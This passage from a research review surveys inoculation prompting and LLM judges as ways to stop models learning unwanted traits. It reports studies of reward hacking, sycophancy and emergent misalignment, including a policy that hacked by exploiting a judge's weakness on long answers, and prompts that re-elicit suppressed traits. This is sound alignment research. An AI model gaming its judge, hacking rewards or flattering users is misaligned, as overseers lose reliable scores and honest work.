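Accuracy may predict hacking poorly because it counts missed hacks and wrongly penalised answers equally. The judge was wrong about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. It mostly erred by penalising innocent answers, which would explain why the policy hacked less but also programmed worse. A researcher using a judge to penalise dishonesty should therefore measure missed lies and wrongly penalised honest answers separately.

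The randomly flipped labels are also an easier problem than a confound, because random errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel over many questions, as random noise in preference pairs does. A judge that favours long answers pushes the policy in the same direction every time. In one run with the language-model judge, the answers grew unusually long, the judge missed more hacks in long answers, and the policy ended up hacking. This was only one run, but a policy can find such a weakness without anyone designing it.

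### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

A researcher who can't fix the score or the training data can change the prompt instead. In inoculation prompting, the researcher trains the policy with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. The aim is for the policy to then show less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they instead began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that prompt after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

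Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training doesn't need to make it more likely in general. If so, inoculation should fail in models where the prompt doesn't bring out the trait.

### Do stronger prompts inoculate better?

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested this prediction in *Inoculation Prompting* using supervised fine-tuning. For each candidate prompt, they measured how strongly it elicited the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it inoculated against that behaviour afterwards.

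| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurants higher because a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing hostile replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong maths answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base | None, because no prompt elicited the behaviour |

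Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly generally inoculated against it better, but the correlations overstate how much this rule helps a researcher choose between relevant prompts. They include neutral and irrelevant prompts, such as "Answer in English", which raise the correlation because they neither elicit the behaviour nor inoculate against it. Three prompts elicited a lot of sycophancy in Gemma but inoculated poorly. Another prompt told the model to behave as if the user's answer was correct, and it became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

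The Qwen 2 result doesn't fit the rule. No prompt made the base model write code that passed only the visible test, yet inoculation still reduced this behaviour after training. Wichers and colleagues think the prompts failed to elicit it because the base model hadn't learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so during fine-tuning, early enough for the inoculation prompt to have an effect. The prompts might also have made the behaviour more probable without producing it in any sampled answer.

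Tan and colleagues have better evidence that elicitation matters, because they changed what a prompt elicited. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then used the same sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. So what a model has learned about a persona can make a prompt inoculate, although the strength of the effect is hard to predict.

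The prediction also held in three cases chosen because prompting couldn't reliably elicit the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a model from learning a new cipher, a safety-trained model from producing hate speech, and a base model from becoming sycophantic. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they tried. They also trained the unwanted trait into an adapter, a small removable set of parameters, and attached it during the main training. This suppressed the trait in all three cases, which suggests that the prompts failed because they couldn't elicit it.

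These results support testing a prompt's strength in the model that will be trained, rather than carrying a prompt over from another model. They don't justify assuming that the strongest of several good prompts will inoculate best. The correlations come from different models doing mostly different tasks, so they can't show whether the rule is stronger in some models than in others.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

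Changing the prompt doesn't change the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own answers, so prompting for the unwanted trait can make it more common in the training data. If answers with the trait score higher, the policy may then learn it faster.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. Without inoculation prompts, which present hacking as acceptable, learning to hack also made the model more misaligned in other situations. One test, for example, gave the model a chance to gain influence by framing a colleague. With inoculation prompts, models still learned to hack, but they scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

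They also trained a version of the same model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The documents did not inoculate this model, although it spoke more favourably of hacking. After learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the models without inoculation, and one of the inoculation prompts became unreliable. The same prompt can work differently in two versions of one model.

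Other results also vary. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. In the benchmark with Qwen3-4B, some inoculated runs hacked little, while others learned to hack almost completely. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. These studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the models may explain only part of the disagreement.

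### When the trait comes back

Inoculation can leave the trait available to other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models whose training had led some of them to identify as Hitler. It reports that with one inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, no model identified as Hitler without a system prompt. When the inoculation prompt returned, 90% of answers did. Misaligned answers to other questions fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but rose to 13% with some test prompts. A different inoculation prompt, about adopting an unexpected character, reduced them only to 6%.

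A negative prompt can also bring the trait back, which is a bigger problem for opposed personas. Riché and colleagues found that prompts which contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords could all elicit the trait. If a researcher inoculates a model with "You are dishonest" and later tests it with "You are not dishonest", the second prompt might make the model less honest than it is with no prompt. The separation between the two prompts would then be small, even though the default persona had improved.

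*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find such prompts. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts brought the trait back more strongly if they produced activations close to those from the inoculated training examples. Similarity in activations predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours. However, the activations are measured before the model answers, so a researcher could use them to choose which prompts to test first.
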